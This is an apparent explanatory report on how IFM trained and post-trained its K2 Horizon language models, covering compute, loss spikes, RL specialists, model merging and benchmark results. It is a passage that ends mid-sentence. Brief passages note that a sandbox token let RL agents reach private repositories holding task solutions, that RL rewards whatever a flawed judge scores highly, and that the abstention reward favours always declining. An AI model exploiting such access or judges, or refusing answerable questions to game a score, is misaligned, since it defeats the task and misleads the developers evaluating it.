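IFM trained all six K2 Horizon models on Nvidia H200 processors and did not use the Cerebras systems that the university had bought. The flagship took less computing than K2-V2, although it has five times as many parameters. It was the hardest model to keep stable, and IFM had to roll its pre-training run back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times.

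### The cluster

Each server holds eight H200 GPUs with 141 gigabytes of memory each. Every GPU has its own 400-gigabit-per-second network connection, and all the connections can run at full speed at once. The cluster also runs other work, so a scheduling program prioritizes jobs.

*K2-Horizon* describes these servers in detail but does not give their number. The figures in *K2-V2* imply that the previous model used 3,200 processors. Each training step used 1,200 sequences, and each group of eight processors handled three of them, which makes 400 groups. K2 Horizon used the same type of server as K2-V2, but not necessarily as many. K2-65B had used 480 older A100s in a cluster that Nvidia hosted.

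### How xLLM divides the work

The flagship is far too large to train on one server. IFM's training software, xLLM, keeps a master copy of the parameters at four bytes each, or 1.5 terabytes in total. AdamW, the algorithm that updates the parameters, also keeps two running averages for each one, which would take another 3 terabytes at the same precision. Together, these would fill the memory of 32 H200 GPUs before training began.

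The eight processors in a server split every layer between them, and each holds 24 of the layer's 192 experts, so a token never has to leave the server to reach an expert. The processors have to exchange results several times per layer, and only the links within a server are fast enough for that.

Different servers work on different text, and none stores the whole model. Each processor keeps a small slice, fetches the other parameters it needs for a layer just before using them, and discards them afterwards. This creates a lot of network traffic, but xLLM avoids much of the delay by fetching parameters while other calculations are running.

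For K2-65B, Liu and colleagues had also used pipeline parallelism, splitting the 80 layers into four blocks on different processors. Processors sit idle while they wait for the previous block's output, and this wastes more time when each group handles only a few sequences per step. IFM dropped pipeline parallelism for K2-V2's pre-training, and xLLM doesn't include it.

### The recipe

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. If it is too high, training becomes unstable, and if it is too low, the model learns less from the same text. Trying many rates on a full-size model would take too much computing, so IFM searched on small ones. The best rate fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of active parameters, so a model with four times as many should use half the rate. In the final runs, the 32B had 8.5 times as many active parameters as the 3.7B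 and used a rate 2.7 times lower, compared with the 2.9 times given by the rule.

For sparse models, IFM had to decide whether inactive experts should count toward model size when it set the learning rate. It trained six-layer models with between 4 and 128 experts, two of them active, and found no consistent trend in the best learning rate. A dense model and the sparsest one did best at the same rate. IFM therefore counted only active parameters and gave the 36B-A4B the same rate as the 3.7B. The evidence is thin because the results were noisy and the experiments also varied the batch size and the length of training.

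AdamW shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which makes the effect of old updates fade. How long an update lasts, as a fraction of the whole run, is roughly

*τ = 1/(η · λ · T)*

where *η* is the learning rate, *λ* is a setting called weight decay and *T* is the number of steps. For the 32B, this is 1/(0.00015 × 0.06 × 1,100,000), or about 0.10, so an update fades over about a tenth of the run. IFM's small-scale work suggested that *τ* should fall with the square root of the number of tokens per parameter. For models trained on the same amount of text, the learning-rate rule already ensures this if they all have the same weight decay, and IFM gave the four 22-trillion-token models the same value.

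IFM relied more on judgement to set the batch size, which is the amount of text in each training step. It had planned 67 million tokens for the flagship, close to what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. When IFM tested half-size batches on three small models, their training error fell by 3–5%. On held-out text, two of the models improved by only 1.1% and 0.4%, and the third got slightly worse. IFM still halved the flagship's batch to 34 million tokens.

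### Averaging instead of slowing down

Developers usually lower the learning rate as pre-training goes on. K2-V2's rate followed a cosine curve towards zero, but once the rate fell below 1% of its peak, the overall size of the model's parameters stopped changing. The team suspected that training had stalled and held the rate at 1% of the peak.

Five of the six K2 Horizon models kept the peak learning rate until the last step of pre-training. IFM then averaged each model's last few checkpoints, which *WSM* (2025) describes as a substitute for learning-rate decay. In an average of four checkpoints, for example, three include the updates made between the first and the second, so those updates count for 75%. Updates between the second and third count for 50%, and those between the third and fourth for 25%. The result resembles a run in which the learning rate fell in steps, though a real decay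 would also have changed the later updates themselves.

In *WSM*'s experiments, averaging checkpoints worked better than a conventional decay at the end of training, and the length of the averaged stretch mattered more than any other choice. IFM used fairly short stretches. The flagship's four checkpoints span the last 1% of its pre-training, and the six checkpoints of the 32B and 36B-A4B span the last 2.3%.

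With a constant learning rate, developers don't have to fix the length of the run in advance. It also suited the flagship, whose data mix changed after 7 trillion tokens. The actual decay came at the start of mid-training. Only the 0.9B model was trained with a cosine schedule and without the averaging.

### One curve for four models

The 3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B-A4B models were each trained on 22 trillion tokens. When the K2 Team divided each model's prediction error, or loss, throughout training by its final loss, the four curves were nearly the same. This division makes every curve end at 1, but the curves could still have differed earlier in training.

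A shared curve would let developers predict a large model's final loss before its run ends. Suppose a small model's loss at 40% of its run was 1.05 times its final loss. If a larger model's loss is 0.945 at the same point, it should finish at about 0.90. If the larger model's loss then drifts away from the curve, something has probably gone wrong.

In *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues at Cerebras showed that this can work. They trained a family of models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. In one run, a numerical fault showed up as a departure from the shared curve well before the loss itself began to rise. They also used the curve's predictable shape to stop unpromising trial runs early.

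Bergsma and colleagues found that curves coincide when models share a learning-rate schedule, a value of *τ* and a number of tokens per parameter. *K2-Horizon* presents its own result as consistent with this finding, but the four K2 Horizon models share only the schedule. The 32B was trained on about 680 tokens per parameter and the 3.7B on about 5,800, and *τ* ranges from 0.04 to 0.10. Meta's Llama 2 models also differ in *τ* and tokens per parameter, and their curves do not coincide.

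The loss curves may look alike because all four K2 Horizon models were trained on so much text per parameter that the curves are nearly flat for most of the run. Small differences would then be hard to see, especially in a plot of unsmoothed losses. The K2 Team also used each model's known final loss to make the comparison, so it shows that the runs were alike but does not test a forecast made in advance.

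Benchmarks can also reveal problems that don't show up in the loss. During mid-training, the 3.7B model's scores on MMLU-Pro and GSM8K suddenly fell by about 28 and 15 points, with no spike in the loss. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint IFM tested.

### The flagship's loss spikes

IFM counts a loss spike when the loss rises above its recent median by more than five times its typical fluctuation. It saved a checkpoint every 250 steps and normally responded to a serious spike by restarting from the latest checkpoint. If that did not help, it restarted from an earlier one, which it calls a rollback. The steps already run after the chosen checkpoint became a discarded branch, with no effect on the final model.

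| Pre-training run | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps | Spikes on discarded branches, % | Spikes in first 40% of run, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 91 |
| 3.7B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 46 |
| 7B | 43 | 3.9 | 21 | 43 |
| 32B | 13 | 1.2 | 5 | 52 |
| 36B-A4B | 5 | 0.5 | 9 | 67 |
| 375B-A23B, phase one | 29 | 13.8 | 69 | 49 |
| 375B-A23B, phase two | 11 | 4.6 | 35 | 62 |

The flagship was trained in two phases, one before the change of data and one after. Many of its loss spikes were harmless, and half of those that remained in phase one's final history lasted four steps or fewer. A more serious spike began at step 84,114, when the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4, and it stayed above 2 for 151 steps. IFM rolled the run back from step 84,547 to step 82,001, and the loss did not spike there again.

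A monitoring program like K2-V2's checked the loss every 30 minutes. It triggered a restart if the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeded 1.2 in at least one of them. These limits suited phase one, where the loss ended at about 0.88. On the new data in phase two, the average loss was still 0.98 at the end, so with the same limits a single step above 1.2 could have triggered a restart. The K2 Team notes that the limits have to be reset when the normal range of the loss changes.

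The worst stretch came near the end of phase one, when the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 around step 199,555. IFM resumed the run from step 199,500, but it failed again at almost the same place. Six of ten attempts got as far as step 199,538, and the loss spiked within the next few steps in five of those. IFM then went back to step 196,000, and the run passed the spot without trouble.

More spikes followed near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got it past the last spike.

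The K2 Team doesn't identify a cause. If each attempt read the same text in the same order, the text alone can't explain the failures, because the run got past it after restarting from an earlier point. A particular batch may have triggered a failure only when the parameters were in a particular state. Tiny rounding differences, accumulated over several thousand steps, could have led the parameters to a different state in which the batch was harmless.

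The team deliberately set no limit on how often the monitoring program can resume from one checkpoint, so that repeated failures would show an engineer which checkpoint was bad. That is reasonable for the first few failures, but an alarm after five or ten attempts would surely have been better than forty restarts.

These restarts can also inflate the spike count, because IFM counts a spike again each time a restarted run repeats it. In phase one, 184 of 267 spikes (69%) were on discarded branches, and a few recurring spikes may account for much of that total.

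The constant learning rate may have made the instability last longer. In the constant-rate runs, 43–67% of spikes came in the first 40% of training, not far from the 40% expected if spikes were spread evenly. For the 0.9B model, whose rate declined, the share was 91%, and most of K2-V2's spikes also came early. The K2 Team suggests that a declining rate suppresses later spikes. This fits the pattern, but the 0.9B model also differs from the others in size, vocabulary and amount of data.

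The team checked whether the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient at each step, could give early warning of a spike. It was unusually high only in the last ten steps before one, by which time the spike may already have begun.

### From 8K to 512K tokens

Pre-training used sequences of 8,192 tokens because longer ones need more computation per token, since attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. For the flagship, a rough calculation suggests that these comparisons take about 13% as much arithmetic as everything else at 8K tokens, and would take about eight times as much in a single document of 512K tokens.

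IFM therefore lengthened the window only in mid-training, and used most of the tokens at the shortest length:

| Flagship mid-training | Context window | Tokens (billions) | Learning rate | Restarts and rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 32K | 1,090 | Falls from 0.00014 to 0.000014 | 17 |
| Stage 2 | 128K | 503 | 0.000014 | 4 |
| Stage 3 | 512K | 117 | 0.000014 | 5 |
| Stage 4 | 512K | 201 | 0.000014 | 7 |

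For the longest documents, xLLM also divides each sequence among groups of processors. At a 512K context window, it splits a sequence four ways for the flagship and sixteen ways for the 7B and 32B. As the window grew, the team again raised the RoPE base, first to 1 million and then to 10 million.

Mid-training was much more stable than pre-training. Only three of its 33 interruptions were rollbacks, and the longest went back 1,249 steps, compared with 4,217 in pre-training.

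After stage 3, the flagship scored 91% on the long-text test RULER at 128K tokens, and the 7B scored 77%. As with K2-V2, IFM reported RULER results only up to a quarter of the full window. The 0.9B had a shorter programme, with stages at 40K and 128K, to keep its memory use low enough for phones.

### How much computing?

Multiplying active parameters by tokens, and the result by 6, gives a rough number of operations. For each token, every active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. The figures below are estimates from this formula, not IFM's own:

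| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Pre-training tokens (trillions) | Pre-training (10²⁴ operations) | Mid-training (10²⁴ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-65B | 65 | 1.4 (both stages) | 0.55 | – |
| K2-V2 | 70 | 12.25 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| K2 Horizon 0.9B | 0.9 | 5.0 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| K2 Horizon 3.7B | 3.8 | 21.9 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| K2 Horizon 7B | 6.9 | 21.9 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| K2 Horizon 32B | 32.2 | 21.9 | 4.2 | 0.37 |
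| K2 Horizon 36B-A4B | 4.7 | 21.9 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| K2 Horizon 375B-A23B | 23.6 | 15.1 | 2.1 | 0.27 |
| All six K2 Horizon models | – | – | 8.4 | 0.8 |

The dense 32B took about twice as much computing as the flagship and accounts for half of the K2 Horizon total. The 36B-A4B came close to the 32B on IFM's tests and took about a seventh as much computing.

The real totals are higher. The formula leaves out the comparisons inside attention and, because of how IFM counts parameters, the output vocabulary. Together they could add almost 20% to the pre-training compute of the two largest models. The table also excludes discarded branches, small-scale experiments and post-training. Writing the synthetic text probably added only a few percent, because generating a token takes about a third as many operations per parameter as training on one, and the main teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, has only about 5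 billion active parameters.

An H200 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision IFM used. If the H200s averaged 40% of that, the flagship's pre-training took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or about 20 days on 3,200 processors. The 40% is an assumption, but it is plausible because K2-65B's 100 days on 480 A100s imply about 42%. Training mixture-of-experts models often achieves a lower percentage, and at 20% the time would double.

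K2-V2 took about eleven times as much computing to train as K2-65B, which came out 18 months earlier. That is close to the growth rate for leading language models, which the research institute Epoch AI estimates at about five times a year. IFM did not keep up that pace with K2 Horizon, whose six models together took about 50% more computing than K2-V2.

Every K2 model was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Epoch AI's *models over 1e25 flop* estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, almost nine times the figure for the K2 Horizon flagship, including mid-training.

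Figures for the leading models of 2026 are less certain. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released this year used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including post-training, and that many used considerably less. The K2 Horizon flagship used about a fortieth of that amount. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic said only "most", so its largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

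A commenter on another LessWrong post, *my picture of the present in ai*, suggested that Anthropic's Mythos took about 10²⁷ operations to train, some 400 times as many as the K2 Horizon flagship. The commenter assumed that 300 megawatts of chips ran for three months at 40% of their top speed. This is an informed guess about Anthropic's resources, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos, found no reliable estimates for recent models. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

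These comparisons understate how much computing K2 Horizon required, because they leave out the computing that other companies used to train its teacher models. IFM only had to run those models.

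## How were the K2 Horizon models turned into agents?

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It writes a command, a program runs it, and the model reads the result before choosing its next step. IFM had trained the K2 Horizon models on recorded agent sessions since the start of mid-training, and post-training was meant to make them reliable. For the flagship, IFM trained five specialist copies with RL, merged them into one model, and fine-tuned that model on 330 billion tokens of demonstrations. RL took 4.7 days and fine-tuning took 8.6. *K2-Horizon* tracks scores on one agent test through all these stages. Most of the improvement came from the demonstrations, though the comparison was unfair to RL.

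### Five specialists

The K2 Team trained separate specialist models because it worried that training one model on every kind of task at once would improve some domains at the expense of others and let a fault in one spread. Specialists were also easier to organize, since different teams could train them on different clusters with their own settings. The drawback is that a skill learned in one domain can't immediately help in the others, as it can when a single model is trained on all of them.

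| Specialist | What it works with | What decides the score | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Web search, a page reader and a local copy of Wikipedia | A model compares the answer with the reference | 32 |
| Knowledge work | A sandbox with files, code and a command line | A model checks the finished files against the task's criteria | 32 |
| Tool use | Business and personal software backed by a database, sometimes with a simulated user | Programs check the final state of the database, and a model checks the rest | 128 |
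| Scientific reasoning | 7,500 hard problems, mainly in maths, science and coding | Programs, or GPT-OSS-120B where a program can't decide | 16 |
| Instruction following and abstention | 15,000 prompts | Programs check requirements such as length, and a model judges the rest | 8 |

For the first K2 Think, IFM had used only problems whose answers a program could check. Judge models let IFM train on reports and spreadsheets too, but RL rewards whatever the judge scores highly, even when the judge is wrong.

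Half of the prompts in the last row are used to train the model when to decline. If a question has a known answer, a correct reply scores 1, a wrong one 0 and declining 0.25. If the model should decline, declining scores 1 and any attempt 0. When a question is clearly answerable, trying scores better on average than declining if the model has more than a 25% chance of being right. But the data contain equal numbers of both kinds of question, and a model that can't tell them apart does best by always declining, which scores 0.625 on average, while always answering scores at most 0.5.

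Agents can also become too dependent on the details of their tools. For the search and knowledge-work specialists, IFM changed the tools' names and descriptions from task to task, but kept them the same across all attempts at one task so that the attempts could be compared fairly. It had already varied the format of tool descriptions during mid-training. A bug in one format hid the fields of a passenger record, so the model sometimes wrote "date_of_birth" where an airline's booking tool required "dob". Fixing the bug raised accuracy on a function-calling test from 74.7% to 77.0%.

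### Learning from long attempts

IFM again used GRPO, but an agent's attempt can run to tens of thousands of tokens, many of them search results or program output. Training uses only the tokens that the model wrote. It tries to reduce

*L = − mean over attempts i of [ (1/nᵢ) · Σₜ ρᵢₜ · Aᵢ · log pᵢₜ ]*

Here *nᵢ* is the number of tokens the model wrote in attempt *i*, *pᵢₜ* is the probability it now gives to token *t*, and *Aᵢ* is the attempt's score relative to the other attempts at the same task. Reducing *L* makes the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely.

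The factor *ρ* corrects for text generated by older versions of the model. Some attempts take far longer than others, and waiting for the slowest would leave processors idle. For agent tasks, IFM therefore kept generating text while it updated the model, so the model could change in the middle of an attempt. One attempt can contain text from several versions, up to five updates old. For each token, *ρ* is the current probability divided by the probability under the version that generated it, capped at 2. A token whose probability has risen from 10% to 15% counts 1.5 times, and one that has risen from 10% to 30% counts twice instead of three times because of the cap.

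Dividing by *nᵢ* gives every attempt equal weight, whatever its length, so each token of a long failed attempt receives a smaller penalty than each token of a short one. This may be one reason attempts grew longer during training, by 15% for search, 32% for knowledge work and 71% for tool use. The K2 Team cautions that these averages also depend on which attempts finished in time for each batch.

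The software for this is called RL360, and IFM assembled much of it from existing programs. One of them, Miles, runs many attempts at once and passes each score to the trainer (LMSYS, 2026). Another, Harbor, runs the agents in their sandboxes. IFM's early version could handle only about 1,024 attempts at a time because the CPUs coordinating the work couldn't keep up with the GPUs, so RL360 splits the coordination among many processes.

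RL360 also separates the model's failures from infrastructure failures. If a crashed sandbox counted as a score of zero, the model would learn to avoid an approach that might have worked. When one attempt crashes, RL360 discards the whole group of attempts at that task, because long attempts crash more often and the remaining attempts would not be a fair sample. An attempt that runs out of room in the context window still counts towards the group's average, but training does not push the model away from it.

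IFM gave the sandboxes an access token so that agents could make more requests to GitHub. At first, the token also mistakenly gave agents access to IFM's private repositories, where they could find the solutions to their tasks.

### What the specialists learned

The knowledge-work specialist improved most. Its average task score rose from 69.3% to 80.3%. Training optimized a version of this score that included penalties for malformed, invented or repeated tool calls, and that version rose from 58.9% to 80.2%. About half of that gain came from avoiding penalties. The share of attempts containing an invalid call fell from 32% to 0.1%, with almost all of the drop in the first 30 training steps.

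IFM also used this specialist to test whether RL teaches new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. The success rate of single attempts rose from 73.3% to 89.3%, and the share of tasks solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 90.7% to 98.1%. Most of the gain was therefore in reliability, which fits what some IFM researchers had concluded from Guru. The tasks that became solvable may not represent new abilities either, because a model with a 1% chance of solving a task will fail all 32 attempts 72% of the time.

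The tool-use specialist's score rose from 47.3% to 53.0%. It made hardly any invalid calls at the start, so it had little room to reduce them.

The search specialist's result is doubtful. Its score rose from 55.4% to 61.8%, but this average excludes attempts that ran out of space in the context window, and the share of those attempts grew from 14% to 22%. If they count as failures, the score rises only from 47.6% to 47.9%. Retrieved text takes up about 84% of a search attempt, so the window fills quickly, and training did not penalize the model for overrunning it. The specialist did beat the mid-trained model on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, by 62.5% to 59.2%, so it had learned something useful.

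### Merging the five

All five specialists started from the same checkpoint, so IFM could directly combine their changes to its parameters. This took a few minutes and required no further training. IFM's method, ISO-RAM, combines two published techniques.

RAM handles most of the parameters. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, found that RL can leave many parameters almost untouched. In their tests, a coding specialist had changed only 3.2% of them, while a specialist in long-term memory had changed 54.3%. Plain averaging weakens changes that only one specialist made. If one of five specialists raises a parameter by 0.01 and the others leave it alone, the average rise is only 0.002. RAM averages over only the specialists that changed the parameter:

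*w = w₀ + (1/k) · Σ τᵢ*

Here *w₀* is the original value, *k* is how many specialists changed it, and *τᵢ* are their changes. The lone change of 0.01 is kept in full. If two specialists made changes of 0.01 and 0.03, the merged change is 0.02. Yuan and colleagues also enlarged changes that only one specialist made, but IFM left that step out.

ISO works on a whole weight matrix at once. Any matrix can be written as *W = U S Vᵀ*, where *V* holds a set of input directions, *S* the strength with which the matrix amplifies each one, and *U* the matching output directions. In *ISO*, Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that RL changes the directions but hardly changes the strengths. Keeping the original strengths lost about 2% of the change that RL had made to one model, compared with 32% for SFT. They caution that a random change of the same size would also leave the strengths nearly constant,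 so this is not special to RL. Merging only requires that keeping the original strengths loses little of the change, and in IFM's specialists the median loss was 1.4%.

ISO therefore keeps the original strengths *S₀* and combines only the changes in direction:

*U′ = polar(U₀ + Σ cᵢ ΔUᵢ)*, and *W′ = U′ S₀ V′ᵀ*

*V′* is computed with the same formula as *U′*. Adding changes can alter the directions' lengths and the angles between them, so the function "polar" restores them to unit length and right angles to one another. The coefficients *cᵢ* prevent double counting. If two specialists made the same change, each gets a coefficient of one half, so the merged model contains the change once. If their changes have nothing in common, each gets a coefficient of 1.

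IFM used ISO for attention and for the expert that always runs. Every token passes through these parts, so all five specialists had changed them. IFM used RAM for everything else, including the experts the router chooses from.

| Test, % | Before RL | Specialist | Merged model | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web research) | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 | 270 |
| GDPval (professional work) | 45.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 104 |
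| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 | 65 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 | 89 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 | 158 |
| AA-Omniscience (avoiding false answers) | 15.1 | 20.8 | 34.9 | 347 |

The only large loss was in banking, where about a third of the specialist's gain disappeared. The merged model did better than the specialist on four of the six tests. The K2 Team attributes this to skills carrying over between domains, which is plausible because a web researcher also benefits from following instructions and making valid tool calls.

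Zhu and colleagues had tested their merging method on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the flagship shows that it can work on one fifty times larger. But the K2 Team does not compare ISO-RAM with plain averaging on the flagship, so it is unclear whether the more complex mathematics was necessary.

### Why the agent learned to wait

After evaluating the merged model, IFM used mainly Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to generate demonstrations to fill the gaps it had found. The 330 billion tokens were more than six times what K2-V2 had processed in fine-tuning.

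The K2 Team studied the flagship's behaviour on Terminal-Bench 2.1 to see what each stage contributed. The benchmark is a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Terminus-2, the harness (the software that connects the model to the computer), keeps one terminal open throughout, so a command can hang or run for minutes without printing anything, and the agent has to decide what to do.

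| | After mid-training | After RL and merging | At release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that passed, % | 37.8 | 46.1 | 70.2 |
| Attempts with an interrupt loop, % | 12.9 | 11.6 | Under 1 |
| Replies in the wrong format, per attempt | 1.49 | 3.26 | 0.11 |

An interrupt loop is a run of at least five turns in which the agent keeps trying to stop or quit something. For example, it might start a long installation, see no output, press Control-C, try again, and interrupt again when it still sees nothing. After mid-training, 62% of turns inside these loops repeated the previous turn's commands exactly. RL made the agent vary its commands more, reducing that share to 0.3%, but hardly reduced the number of loops.

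Fine-tuning almost eliminated the loops by showing the agent waiting when the screen had not changed. In the Terminus-2 demonstrations, the agent waited in 70% of the turns that followed an unchanged screen. It had not waited in any of the 446 such turns in the terminal sessions used in the last stage of mid-training. By release, nearly all of the model's repeated commands were waits. The model also finished its attempts in an average of 25 turns, down from 44, though Anthropic's Fable-5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 needed about 11 and passed more often.

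The RL specialists never practised in Terminus-2, so they were never rewarded for waiting for a silent terminal. Their failure to learn this therefore doesn't show that demonstrations work better than RL. RL strengthens behaviours a model already shows sometimes, in situations where it can try them and receive a score, whereas a demonstration can supply a missing behaviour. But the merged model had begun to wait in about half of the cases where it repeated a command, so RL in Terminus-2 might well have taught the same habit.

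The fine-tuning data, by contrast, used the test's own harness format. This makes the 24-point gain harder to interpret, although it is not the same as training on the test's tasks. Part of the gain probably comes from knowing the interface, since RL had more than doubled the number of badly formatted replies and fine-tuning nearly eliminated them. Stopping the loops can explain less than half of the gain, even if every looping attempt had failed before fine-tuning and passed afterwards. The rest may come from skills learned from stronger teacher models.

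The 32B is better evidence for the value of demonstrations because it passed 62.6% without any RL, though it too was tested in a familiar format. Running the flagship's merged and released checkpoints in a harness new to both would show how much of the improvement carries over.

### What changed for the smaller models

| Model | RL | SFT (billions of tokens) | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 375B-A23B | Five specialists, merged | 330 | SFT |
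| 36B-A4B and 32B | None | 270 | SFT |
| 7B and 3.7B | Specialists, merged | 250 | Training against repetition |
| 0.9B | Maths and coding in turn, then two specialists, merged | None | Learning from several teachers |

For the small models, IFM started the coding specialist from a checkpoint already trained with RL on mathematics. This worked better than starting from the mid-trained model.

Training on long tasks left the 7B and 3.7B models prone to "doom loops", in which a model repeats a passage until it reaches its length limit. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a new version of the Arabic model, explains that such loops are hard to escape because each repetition makes the next one more likely. Words like "Wait", which reasoning models overuse, can start them.

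IFM's remedy was Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), which Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, had invented to remove clichés from AI-written stories. IFM collected the models' own looping answers. FTPO looks only at the token where the unwanted text begins. If a loop starts with "Wait", that token is the rejected choice, and other tokens that the model considered plausible there, perhaps "So" or "The", are the preferred ones. For each preferred token, training reduces

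*softplus(m − (y₊ − y₋))*

where *y₊* and *y₋* are the model's raw scores for the preferred and rejected tokens. Once the preferred token leads by the margin *m*, training on that pair stops. Two further terms hold the scores near their original values, with less freedom for the rest of the vocabulary, so the model does not forget how to use "Wait" elsewhere or change its writing in general.

The K2 Team says this almost eliminated the endless answers and left standard benchmark scores about the same. Performance improved most on agent tasks, because a single endless reply can stall a whole job. The published Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam scores for these two models come from checkpoints made after this step. The models' other scores apparently come from earlier checkpoints, so a single checkpoint may not match all the published scores.

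The 0.9B model needed the most improvisation. When IFM applied its mathematics RL to a late mid-training checkpoint, the model's output became much less varied and its performance fell. The loss of variety is especially harmful under GRPO, which needs varied attempts to compare. IFM switched to a round of mathematics, a round of coding, and then one more of each. Mathematics began to improve again after the coding round. IFM then trained separate specialists in instruction following and science, and added their changes together.

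The 0.9B model finished training with on-policy distillation from several teachers instead of SFT. The small model writes its own answers, and the teachers' probabilities for each next token show where it should have chosen a different one. SFT would have trained it only on text written by other models, which rarely contains the mistakes that a model of this size makes.

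## How good are the K2 Horizon models?

The 375B flagship was among the better open-weight models when it came out in September 2026. It was strong at office work done through software and weak at research-level science. But Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, a much smaller model available since August, beat it on most of the tests where IFM reports scores for both. The 7B and 3.7B stand out more clearly among models of their own size, though one of their best results is open to doubt.

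### The flagship and four larger rivals

*K2-Horizon* compares the flagship with four open-weight models: GLM-5.2, MiniMax M3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling. All four have more parameters in total, and only MiniMax M3 uses as few per token. Nemotron did worse than the flagship on all 17 measures they share, and Inkling did worse on 13 of 18. GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3 were closer to the flagship or better. The last column shows GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model from OpenAI.

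| Test | Task | K2 Horizon 375B | GLM-5.2 | MiniMax M3 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (Elo rating) | Professional work, delivered as files | 1,441 | 1,498 | 1,380 | 1,569 |
| τ³-Banking, % | Customer service for a simulated bank | 34.0 | 34.6 | 15.3 | 31.1 |
| Toolathlon-Verified, % | Long jobs that use several programs | 65.3 | 59.9 | 53.7 | 67.5 |
| AutomationBench, % | Workflows across simulated business apps | 25.3 | 26.2 | 20.5 | 33.5 |
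| Apex-Agents, % | Jobs from professional services | 24.8 | 26.9 | 23.8 | 28.6 |
| MCPMark, % | Jobs with tools connected through MCP, a common standard | 67.7 | 72.4 | 48.8 | 66.9 |
| BrowseComp, % | Difficult web research | 72.8 | – | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| WildClawBench, % | Open-ended agent tasks | 50.9 | 55.0 | 56.4 | 50.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, % | Jobs at a command line | 70.2 | 77.9 | 65.2 | 80.9 |
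| SciCode, % | Programs for scientific research | 42.7 | 50.5 | 45.4 | 52.5 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA, % | Questions about how a large program works | 48.4 | 46.4 | 42.3 | – |
| SWE-bench Pro, % | Changes to real software projects | 42.6 | 46.7 | 43.8 | 48.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, % | Expert questions in many subjects | 32.0 | 41.1 | 39.0 | 39.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, % | Difficult science questions | 87.3 | 89.5 | 92.9 | 91.1 |
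| CritPt, % | Research-level physics problems | 8.6 | 20.9 | 3.7 | 20.6 |
| AA-LCR, % | Questions about long documents | 76.0 | 76.7 | 80.3 | 78.3 |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy, % | Factual questions | 23.0 | 24.3 | 16.7 | 42.7 |
| AA-Omniscience non-hallucination, % | Declining instead of answering wrongly | 74.7 | 73.7 | 81.6 | 7.4 |

Among the five open-weight models, the flagship came first on Toolathlon-Verified and SWE-Atlas-QnA and second on eight other measures. GLM-5.2 took first place on one of those eight, CritPt, with a score more than twice as high. GLM-5.2 is the better model overall on these figures, leading on 14 of the 17 measures they share, but it has twice as many parameters. The flagship leads MiniMax M3, which is closer to it in size, on 10 of 18 measures.

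An Elo rating comes from pairwise comparisons, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side will win. GLM-5.2's 57-point lead on GDPval-AA means the judges should prefer its work about 58% of the time. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets human experts at 1,000 on this scale, so the flagship should beat an expert in about 93% of comparisons. However, the judges are language models, so their preference is weak evidence that the flagship's work is better than an expert's.

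Several of the flagship's leads are too small to mean much. Toolathlon-Verified has 108 tasks, so its 5.4-point lead over GLM-5.2 is about six tasks. The K2 Team also points out that the flagship beat GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, on this test, but that lead is half a point, or about half a task. IFM ran MCPMark's 129 tasks once, and on a test of that size, chance alone can easily move a score by four points.

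IFM wrote on the model's launch page that it took rivals' scores from Artificial Analysis where it could, and otherwise measured them itself. Both of the flagship's first places seem to be on tests where IFM measured the rivals' scores, so they depend on IFM having got the best performance out of the other models. The BrowseComp row is the least reliable, because the rivals' scores come from their own developers, each using different software.

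The non-hallucination score is more a sign of caution than of the "strong factual grounding" the K2 Team sees in it. Out of 100 factual questions, the flagship would answer 23 correctly and 19 or 20 wrongly, and more or less decline the other 57 or 58. GPT-5.6 Luna would get 43 right and 53 wrong. Someone who can't check the answers would be better off with K2 Horizon, while someone who can might prefer Luna, which gets nearly twice as many right.

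### Was it the strongest or second-strongest open model?

The K2 Team writes that the flagship was the strongest or second-strongest open-weight model on most agentic and coding benchmarks when it was released. This is true of 8 of the 12 tests in the team's own comparison. But the team left out some of the strongest open-weight models of the time, including Kimi K3, which IFM had used as a teacher.

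It also leaves out Qwen3.8 27B, although that model appears in the K2 Team's table for the 32B. Combining the two tables gives an unflattering result:

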